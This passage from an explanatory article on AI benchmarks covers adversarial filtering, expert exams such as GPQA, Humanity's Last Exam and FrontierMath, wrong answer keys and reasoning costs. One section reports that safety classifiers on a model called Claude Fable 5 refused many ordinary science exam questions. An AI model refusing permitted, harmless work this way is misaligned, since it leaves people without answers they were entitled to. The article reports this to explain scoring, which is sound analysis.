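| Reasoning effort | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
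|---|---|---|
| None | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | $26,098 | $17,332 |

In the provider's harness, the cost fell with every increase in effort. In the standard harness it moved up and down, but maximum effort was the cheapest setting and also had the best score, 62.7%. This is probably because a model that reasons more before each move makes fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request that includes the notes or history so far. Ranking these runs from most to least expensive would almost reverse their order by reasoning effort.

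In its 99.9% run, at high effort in the provider's harness, Astra typically needed fewer actions than people did but cost about 27 times as much. The run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before small bonuses for success. If the human cost covered only the electricity equivalent of running a brain, which ARC Prize puts at 0.067 cents per game, Astra would be about 500,000 times as expensive. That comparison is uneven because Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and staff.

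## Adversarial filtering: keeping the questions that models get wrong

Limits on cost and actions restrict search, but they don't stop a system from guessing an answer from clues in the question. Nie, Williams and colleagues point out in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) that in an early data set of questions about photographs, "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the questions that began "how many", so a system could get many of them right without looking at the photograph. People who write test questions leave clues like this without noticing, and a model that trains on thousands of their questions learns to use them.

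Adversarial filtering removes such clues automatically, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance what they are. The designer runs one or more models on a large pool of candidate questions and keeps the questions they get wrong, or the wrong answer options they choose.

### Replacing wrong answers that are too easy

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method with a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Each question gives one video caption and the start of the next, and the system picks the likeliest of four endings. After a woman sits down at a piano on stage, for example, the right ending has her nervously setting her fingers on the keys. The right ending usually came from the real next caption. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and a loop chose among them:

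1. Assign nine of the wrong endings to each question.
2. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train the filter models on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the test part, find the wrong endings that the filter rates as less plausible than the real one. These are the easy ones.
5. Replace two easy endings per question with unused endings that the filter rates as more plausible.
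6. Make a new random split and repeat until the filter's accuracy stops falling.

The filter combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length or its use of common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People then checked the endings and removed gibberish and any wrong ending that seemed better than the real one. The finished test had about 113,000 questions and cost roughly 20 cents per question. The best model scored 59.2%, while five people voting together scored 88% on a sample of 100 questions.

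SWAG stayed difficult for models for about two months, until Google released BERT, a much stronger language model, in October 2018. BERT scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. When they retrained BERT on the endings alone, without the first caption, its score fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still scored 60.4%, more than any earlier model had scored on the intact test. BERT could usually identify the machine-written endings without the caption describing what had happened in the video.

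A stronger filter alone could not have fixed this. When Zellers and colleagues reran the loop with BERT as the filter, BERT's accuracy on endings from SWAG's text generator never fell below roughly 75%, because there were too few convincing endings to swap in. With endings from GPT, an early OpenAI language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, to filter them. It also added passages from how-to articles, which are longer than captions. Longer endings make machine writing easier for a filter to detect, so BERT's accuracy on the articles settled at about 35% with one-sentence endings and 50% with three-sentence ones. But people also notice nonsense more easily in longer endings, so the designers compromised on two sentences.

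On the captions, people at first picked the real ending only 60% of the time, because the filtering loop had selected wrong endings that looked right to people too. Several rounds of human checking raised this to 94%. On the final 70,000 questions, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

### Removing questions that simple classifiers can predict

SWAG's loop needs many spare wrong answers and has to retrain its filter in every round. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) avoids both requirements by deleting whole questions from a finished set. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) devised it for *WinoGrande*, a test in which the system decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

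The questions came in pairs that differ by a word or two. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. Anyone who understands the sentence knows that "exciting" refers to the balls and "dull" to the blocks. But a system can also get both right by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loves. This flaw is hard to see in a single question, but a model can exploit it when thousands of questions share it.

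AFLite ran on WinoGrande as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 questions, then discard those questions. RoBERTa converts each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers, called its features.
2. Pick 10,000 of these at random and train a simple classifier to predict the answers from the features.
3. Use the classifier to predict the answers to all the others.
4. Do this 64 times with different random picks. A question's predictability score is the share of its predictions that were right.
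5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, ignoring any that score below 0.75.
6. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify for deletion, or fewer than 10,000 remain.

Suppose the classifiers predict the answer to a question 50 times and are right 45 times. The question's score is 0.90, so AFLite may delete it. If they are right 30 times, the score is 0.60 and AFLite keeps it.

The procedure left 12,282 questions. People scored 94.0% on the test portion. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including the deleted ones, but did no better than chance when it trained only on questions that had survived the filter.

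Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to other data sets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, including SNLI, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% after filtering. The filter had also shrunk the training data, but that was not the main reason for the drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on the unfiltered test when trained on an equally small random sample.

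Le Bras and colleagues also had evidence that AFLite removes misleading clues as well as easy questions. They trained RoBERTa on a filtered version of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a separate set of sentence pairs designed to catch systems that rely on shared words. On one part of HANS it scored 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on the full data, which was three times as large. However, human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after the stricter filtering. They concede that the filter may have deleted some questions that were simply easy.

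### Writing questions until a model fails

Adversarial NLI had people try to fool the model directly. (NLI stands for natural language inference, the task that SNLI tests.) A writer saw a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a statement to match. The model's answer appeared immediately. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled disagreements.

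One passage described melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer claimed that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly classified this as following from the passage.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. The target was BERT in the first round, a group of RoBERTa models trained on the first round's questions in the second, and a stronger group in the third. The third round also used a wider range of passages. Writers needed an average of 3.4 tries per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the later ones. The project produced about 169,000 examples, with 3,200 in the test set. The target model had got every test question wrong, and other people had confirmed each one.

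Even after training on the new data, the best model, XLNet, averaged only 55.1% across the rounds, where guessing would give 33%. RoBERTa scored 48.9% in the second round and 44.4% in the third. A version given the writers' statements without the passages scored 46.3% and 42.8%, so the passages added less than three percentage points in either round.

In 2020, Facebook researchers launched Dynabench, a website that made collecting questions that models get wrong a continuing process. Volunteers and paid writers tried to fool current models at several language tasks, and the organisers could start another round with a stronger model. Its documentation gave the fact that "benchmarks saturate" as one reason to abandon conventional fixed tests, according to Bowman and Dahl.

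### How long the tests held

| Benchmark | Filter or target model | Best score at release | People | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | Four simple style models | 59.2% | 88% | Over 86% within two months |
| HellaSwag (2019) | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 95.6% | 95.3% in March 2023 |
| WinoGrande (2019) | Classifiers using RoBERTa's features | 79.1% | 94.0% | 91.2% by January 2022 |
| Adversarial NLI (2019) | BERT, then RoBERTa | 55.1% | Not measured | Most models still near chance on rounds two and three in 2021, without training on its data |

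HellaSwag extrapolated from the models of 2019 and estimated that, unless algorithms improved, reaching human-level performance would take over 100,000 years of computing on a single GPU. GPT-4 nearly reached that level less than four years later.

A system called UNICORN holds the WinoGrande record. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports its score but says it reflects little progress in common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). That is lower than UNICORN's score but probably better evidence of general ability, since UNICORN had trained on this kind of question.

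Designers were still using versions of the method in 2025. For BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Mehran Kazemi and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced 23 older reasoning tasks with harder ones and revised each until two reference models both scored below 70%. For BrowseComp, OpenAI asked people to write 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and to confirm that several of the company's models failed on them. One of those models was an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent, but the released version solved about half the questions. Failure by one version of a system is therefore weak evidence that the next will fail. Humanity's Last Exam, also from 2025, screened its candidate questions against then-current models too.

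### Why the filter model looks worse than it is

A test made from one model's mistakes is biased against that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the designer keeps only the 400 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 60%. B looks far better, even though the two models are equally good.

In practice, models share many of their mistakes, which causes another distortion. Suppose model C correctly answers every question that A does, plus 100 that A gets wrong.

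| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 400 that A got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A (the filter) | 60% | 0% |
| B (as good as A, with independent mistakes) | 60% | 60% |
| C (better than A, but with similar mistakes) | 70% | 25% |

C is the best of the three, but it scores 35 points lower than B on the filtered test. Bowman and Dahl warn that adversarial filtering rewards researchers for building models that are different without being better. A developer could even avoid the filter model's training data just so that their own model makes different mistakes.

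Adversarial NLI provides a real example. The table shows how BERT and RoBERTa did when both had trained only on older data sets.

| Test | Target model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial NLI, round one | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial NLI, round two | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial NLI, round three | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa was slightly better on the ordinary test and far better on questions aimed at BERT, but worse on questions aimed at RoBERTa, where it scored below random guessing.

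Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four data sets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, and ranked all 18 on every filtered test. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model, but the rankings changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places on tests filtered with the same underlying model, and none rose.

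Some of the instability was probably noise. After the strongest filter ran on MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI that covers several genres of text, every model scored between about 35% and 45%, down from 80% to 90% for most of them. When scores are this close to each other and to chance, a few lucky guesses can move a model several places in the ranking. Noise is a weaker explanation for the drop in models related to the filter, because the change was nearly always in the same direction.

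The model used as the filter can still get the highest score, despite its handicap. BERT-Large was the filter for HellaSwag and still scored higher than any other model at release. HellaSwag's filtering loop replaced wrong endings instead of keeping only the questions that BERT had failed, and people then replaced more of the endings, so the final test wasn't limited to questions BERT had got wrong.

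### Why mistakes in the answer key survive

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the filter model solves 80% of the other 950. The 190 sound questions it fails stay in the test. All 50 faulty ones stay too, assuming the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. Filtering therefore raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

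In general, if a share e of the questions have wrong keys and the filter solves a share s of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys in the filtered test is

e / [ e + (1 − e)(1 − s) ]

The problem gets worse as the filter model improves.

| Sound questions that the filter solves | Questions left out of 1,000 | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 95% | about 98 | 51% |

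With the strongest filter in the table, a perfect system would score only 49%. A designer might mistake that low score for a sign that the test is difficult.

The checks in Adversarial NLI fit this pattern. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 29.7% of the statements. Other people confirmed the writer's label for only some of these, or 18.3% of all statements, which left 38% of the model's apparent mistakes unconfirmed. The unconfirmed share rose to about half in the second and third rounds, which used stronger models. Writers had to be more inventive in those rounds, which may have made their labels more doubtful.

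Phang and colleagues found something similar in two finished data sets, SNLI and MNLI. Five people had labelled each test question, and a question qualified if at least three chose the same label. The filter first removed questions on which the labellers had agreed strongly, and stronger filters kept questions on which they had agreed less.

When labellers disagree on a question, the answer key may be wrong, or the question may be ambiguous or just hard. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of these questions fell into each group. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". They suggest that most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued for yes. A benchmark with many such questions partly tests whether a model can guess the majority opinion.

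### What the filter removes

Bowman and Dahl object that filtering can also systematically remove skills that the task requires but the filter model has already mastered. Suppose an arithmetic test contains multiplication and long division, and the filter model is already good at multiplication. Filtering will then remove nearly all the multiplication questions. If a later model is better at division but has become unreliable at multiplication, its score will rise and the test won't reveal the new weakness. The remaining questions may cover the filter model's weaknesses well, but they no longer represent the task.

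WinoGrande's questions came in pairs so that a system relying on a word association would tend to get one of the two wrong, but AFLite often deleted only one question of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions were unpaired, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half. It adds that many of the remaining questions don't meet the original criteria for Winograd schemas.

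### What designers can do about it

The simplest remedy for wrong answer keys is to have people check the questions after filtering. In the example with 240 surviving questions, removing 40 of the 50 with wrong keys brings the error rate back down to 5%. Reviewers also have fewer questions to read than if they had checked all 1,000 at the start. Adversarial NLI included this step, and when an expert later examined 500 questions from each round, only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had debatable labels. But reviewers can't settle a question on which reasonable people disagree. For such questions, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more opinions and asking models to predict how people's answers are split.

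Filtering with several models can make the rankings fairer, depending on how the designer combines their results. Suppose four models each solve 60% of the questions, independently of one another, and the designer filters with three of them. If the designer keeps only the questions that all three fail, 6.4% remain, and the three filter models score zero while the fourth scores 60%. If the designer keeps every question that at least one of the three fails, 78% remain. Each filter model then scores 49% and the fourth still scores 60%, so the filter models' disadvantage shrinks from 60 percentage points to 11.

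The lenient rule also keeps wrong answer keys from building up as much. If three independent filters each solve 80% of sound questions and 5% of submissions have wrong keys, about 10% of the surviving questions have wrong keys under the lenient rule, compared with 87% under the strict one. However, the lenient rule makes the test easier. In 2024, OpenAI used a lenient rule for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, keeping a question if at least one of four model answers was wrong.

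These figures assume the filters make independent mistakes, but related models don't. The later rounds of Adversarial NLI used several RoBERTa models that differed mainly in their random starting points, and RoBERTa was still at a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues think a varied group of filters might make the rankings fairer. They doubt it would fix the low agreement among labellers, because they saw low agreement with every filter they tried.

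Another option, which Bowman and Dahl suggest, is to aim questions at each model and compare how hard the models are to fool. Nie and colleagues used their records to make this comparison. On Wikipedia passages, the share of attempts that produced a confirmed mistake fell from 18.3% in the first round to 6.9% in the third, which suggests the later models were more robust. The method is expensive because people have to write new questions for every model.

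An easier safeguard is to publish results on the filtered and unfiltered questions together. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) does this for ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples of everyday moral judgements. BERT-Large outscored GPT-3 on the ordinary test, 56.1% to 39.3%, but GPT-3 outscored BERT-Large on the filtered test, 32.3% to 27.7%.

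The reversal has at least two possible explanations. BERT-Large had trained on thousands of ETHICS examples, while GPT-3 had seen only a few, so BERT-Large may have learned clues that the filter then removed. Or BERT-Large may have shared more of the filter's mistakes than GPT-3 did. The two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but reporting both lets readers see that the ranking is in doubt.

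OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, has 5,000 conversations, including a "Hard" subset of 1,000 that leading models had handled badly. The company's o3 model scored 60% on the full set and 32% on the Hard subset.

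## Exams written to defeat experts and current models

A filter can only choose among the questions people give it, so some designers begin with much harder ones. Specialists wrote the questions in GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, on the theory that questions that take years of training to answer will also be hard for machines. All three exams use short answers that software can mark. To decide which questions were hard enough, GPQA's designers tried them on people with web access, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried them on AI models, and FrontierMath's designers relied mainly on other mathematicians.

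### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues from New York University and Anthropic released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and each has four options. Specialists in a question's field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields, who could search the web as much as they liked, got 34%.

Most published scores are for a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, a question was included only if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. The experts' agreement helps confirm the answer key, and the non-experts' failure suggests that a web search isn't enough. But three non-experts are a small sample. If each had an even chance of finding the answer online, the question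 would still pass the non-expert check half the time.

In a physics question on the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page, two quantum states last for 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose an energy difference large enough to tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. By the uncertainty principle, a state that lasts for a time τ has an energy uncertainty of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only the 10⁻⁴ option is larger. The calculation takes one division, but a test-taker who doesn't know the principle may not know what to search for.

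### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, which cover over a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About 14% of the questions include an image. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options make up 24% of the exam, and the rest require an exact short answer.

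The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question got in could also be a co-author of the paper. Questions then went through several stages:

1. The contributor submitted a question, its answer and a detailed solution.
2. Several leading models tried it. The question went forward if they all failed or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing.
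3. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field suggested improvements, with one to three reviews per question.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts at the second stage. About 13,000 questions went on to human review, 6,000 became candidates and 2,500 made up the public exam. They also kept a private set to check whether models had overfitted to the public questions.

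Contributors had to write questions that a simple search would not answer. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options. These rules reduce lucky guesses but do not rule them out. One published question is about a small paired bone in the tail muscles of hummingbirds and asks how many paired tendons it supports. A system that guessed a number from 1 to 10 would have a fair chance of being right.

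### FrontierMath

Answers to FrontierMath problems are much harder to guess. Epoch AI, the research group behind the exam, says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that mathematicians wrote original problems, which typically take a researcher in the relevant area several hours and in the hardest cases several days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, submissions went through blind review and had to have less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly. The original collection had 300 problems in the lower tiers and 50 in Tier 4.

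Models also influenced which problems went into Tier 4. Scientific American reported that mathematicians at a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025 earned $7,500 for each problem they wrote that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve.

A published problem asks for a polynomial p(x) of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. Further conditions fix the polynomial's coefficients, and the answer is p(19), a 25-digit number that nobody could guess. But a solver who remembers that the Chebyshev polynomials, a well-known family, have this property can compute the answer in a few lines of code without proving anything.

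Models can write and run code during the exam. Epoch AI limits each attempt to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and forces the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. The answer is a short Python program that must return the right value within 30 seconds. Only 12 problems are public, so a model can't memorise the whole exam from the web.

OpenAI, however, funded FrontierMath and can see many of its problems, including a subset to which it has exclusive access. Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with them.

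### Scores from launch to autumn 2026

The table shows how scores rose. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis each ran their own tests, and the latter's results appear in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* and *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. The first scores on the corrected FrontierMath come from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The latest figures come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort.

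| Exam | Model | Score | Tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | None | Vals AI |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.3% | None | Vals AI |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 73.2% | None | Vals AI |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | None | Artificial Analysis |
| HLE | GPT-4o | 2.7% | None | Phan and colleagues |
| HLE | GPT-5 | 25.3% | None | Phan and colleagues |
| HLE, text-only questions | Claude Fable 5, with help from Opus 4.8 | 55.5% | None | Artificial Analysis |
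| HLE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | Yes | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Python | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Not listed | OpenAI |

GPQA Diamond no longer separates the best models. In September 2026, the top two on Vals AI's list were a quarter of a percentage point apart, a difference of one answer across two runs of the exam. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

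The launch scores on HLE were low partly because the organisers rejected questions that models could answer. Phan and colleagues think even the few correct answers partly reflect chance, since a model that fails a question once may get it right the next time. They warn against reading much into small gains near zero. They also asked each model how confident it was. A model that says it is 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten, but GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy typically differed by 89 percentage points. GPT-5's gap was 50 points.

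Tools now make some difference on HLE. Fable 5 scored 55.5% without them and 63.8% with them, although the figures come from different testers, one of which, Artificial Analysis, leaves out the questions with images. Because the exam is public, a web search might also find the answers.

FrontierMath went from very hard to nearly solved in less than a year. Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* lists GPT-5 Pro as the leader on the original Tier 4, with 6 of 48 problems solved. OpenAI gives Astra's later score as a rounded 98%, which would match solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4 (97.6%).

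OpenAI had access to some of the problems, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI lists Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at 87.8% each, or 36 of 41, so a very high score is possible without seeing problems in advance, though access could still have contributed to OpenAI's last few points.

Earlier results depended far more on who ran the test. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online critique, complains that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini while Epoch AI reported 11%. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, OpenAI's figure for Astra (96.0%) nearly matches Artificial Analysis's. Differences in tools or time can affect scores much more on mathematics problems that allow code and long calculations than on multiple-choice questions.

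### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, became suspicious of HLE's biology and chemistry questions and audited them in 2025. It used a literature-searching agent called Crow, together with independent experts, to compare the official answers to 321 text-only questions with published research (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question.

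*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* quotes FutureHouse's estimate that 29% of answers, plus or minus 3.7 points, were contradicted. It also quotes a separate estimate for a health-focused subset, in which experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under another way of counting.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives. Contributors won prizes for questions that models got wrong, and a wrong answer key easily produces such a question. A low error rate among the submissions would have been enough to cause the problem, because selecting questions that models got wrong concentrates wrong keys. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had one, they would have made up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that beat the models. Human reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers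 are wrong* says they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

GPQA Diamond's rule gives better protection, since a specialist must reach the official answer independently. However, the index site labindex.pages.dev cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid. The best models now score above 92%, so either the estimate is too high or models pick the official answer to some faulty questions.

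FutureHouse released a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that it had vetted. In February 2026, another team published HLE-Verified, which covers the whole exam. HLE-Verified verified 641 questions without changes, revised 1,170 and marked 689 as uncertain. Seven models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version. A revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer, so the share of questions revised is not an error rate.

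### How wrong keys create a false ceiling

If a fraction w of the answers in an exam's key are wrong, even a perfect system scores only 1 − w, and the missing marks look like a lack of ability. Dividing a system's score by 1 − w estimates its accuracy on the questions whose keyed answers are correct, provided that it never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

How much room models have left to improve on HLE depends heavily on whether the error rate in biology and chemistry is typical of the whole exam. Those two subjects make up 18% of the questions. If 29% of their answers are wrong and the answers in all other subjects are right, a perfect system would score about 95%, and Fable 5.1's 65.0% means it solves roughly 69% of the sound questions. If every subject has the same error rate, a perfect system would score 71%, and Fable 5.1 already solves about 92% of the sound questions.

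Wrong answer keys can also reward memorisation, because a system loses the mark for giving the correct answer and gets it for reproducing the published one. A system that scores well above the ceiling has probably been exposed to the key or tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath had a false ceiling of this kind. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many problems were too hard for the models of the time. Between them, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI thought further attempts would raise the total to no more than 70%. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed 10%, to be cautious. The remaining 20% seemed out of reach.

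The assumption was far too optimistic. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were right. On 12 June, it released a corrected version after human review.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
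| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical". In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the commentator abvx says, without giving a source, that many were lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking program. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice in a problem that takes an expert days.

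Every model's score rose when the group corrected the problems, and the rankings stayed similar. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro had the best score, 50%, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. If a third of the answers were wrong, the highest possible score was about 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro was solving about three-quarters of the problems that had correct answers. After the correction, Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

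The jump from 50% to 87% reflects both better answer keys and a better model, and these figures can't separate the two effects. Models were already improving quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 early in 2026, and the correction could not account for most of the rise since then. The old scores were still a fair guide to which models were better at mathematics, since the rankings barely changed, but they were a poor guide to how much of the exam remained unsolved.

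An audit that relies on AI has its own bias, because a model is most likely to flag a problem when its answer disagrees with the key. If the model makes the same mistake as the problem's author, the error may go unnoticed and the model is given credit for a wrong answer. Human review of the flagged problems prevents false corrections but doesn't catch these shared mistakes. The corrected scores may therefore be slightly too high, though the original scores were far too low.

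### When a refusal counts as an error

A model can also lose marks on questions it could have answered. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate programs that screened each prompt for sensitive topics, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The classifiers often flagged ordinary exam questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the tester could then either accept a refusal or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

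Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond depended heavily on how flagged questions were handled, so neither of the two results below measures how much science the model knows. When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, Vals AI recorded 93.18%, the second-best score at the time. When refusals were marked wrong, the score was 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place, close to GPT-4o from 2024.

The two scores limit the share of questions the classifiers could have blocked. It must be at least 37.6%, because Opus 4.8 added 37.6 points, and at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly itself. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions that reached it, which is consistent with a strong model that did not receive about two-fifths of the exam.

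An overall average can hide the effect of refusals. Marking refusals wrong lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's main index, which covers many kinds of work, by only 0.22 points. In Artificial Analysis' tests on HLE, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and fell back to Opus 4.8, so its record score there also depended partly on Opus 4.8's answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) says such fallbacks happened mostly on science questions.

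Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully solve this, because the score then covers a different set of questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the mixed pair passed 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, or Opus 4.8 may have been worse at them.

How to score refusals depends on what the reader wants to know. A chemist deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 should count them as failures, since a refusal is no use in the laboratory. Someone tracking what AI can do needs both the accuracy on answered questions and the number refused. If a tester publishes only one percentage, one of these readers won't have the figures they need.

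### What the exams measure

The main criticism of HLE is that it rewards stored knowledge. Metacelsus, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a comment on the FutureHouse audit, accuses the question writers of aiming for "gotchas" instead of depth. The example is a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, whose official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that may not be a gas and of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. The hummingbird question is better, but answering it still depends mainly on having read the right anatomy paper, because no one could work out the number of tendons by reasoning.

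FrontierMath is less open to this complaint, since each problem is new and most need a long calculation. Critics have instead questioned how difficult it is. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that o3-mini did almost as well on the hardest of the original three tiers as it did overall. The critique suggests that a similar share of the problems in each tier needed few ideas, so outsiders can learn little from a score about how good a mathematician the model is. The polynomial problem shows how this can happen. It looks hard but becomes much easier once the solver recognises the right family of polynomials, and the marking program doesn't check whether the solver understood why that family works.

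Mathematicians mostly have to produce proofs. On the day Epoch AI announced Fable 5's 88%, Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the best AI system had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of new research-level problems. The two results concern different problems, and ten is a very small sample, but they suggest that a model could be better at finding a correct value than at writing a proof that experts would accept.

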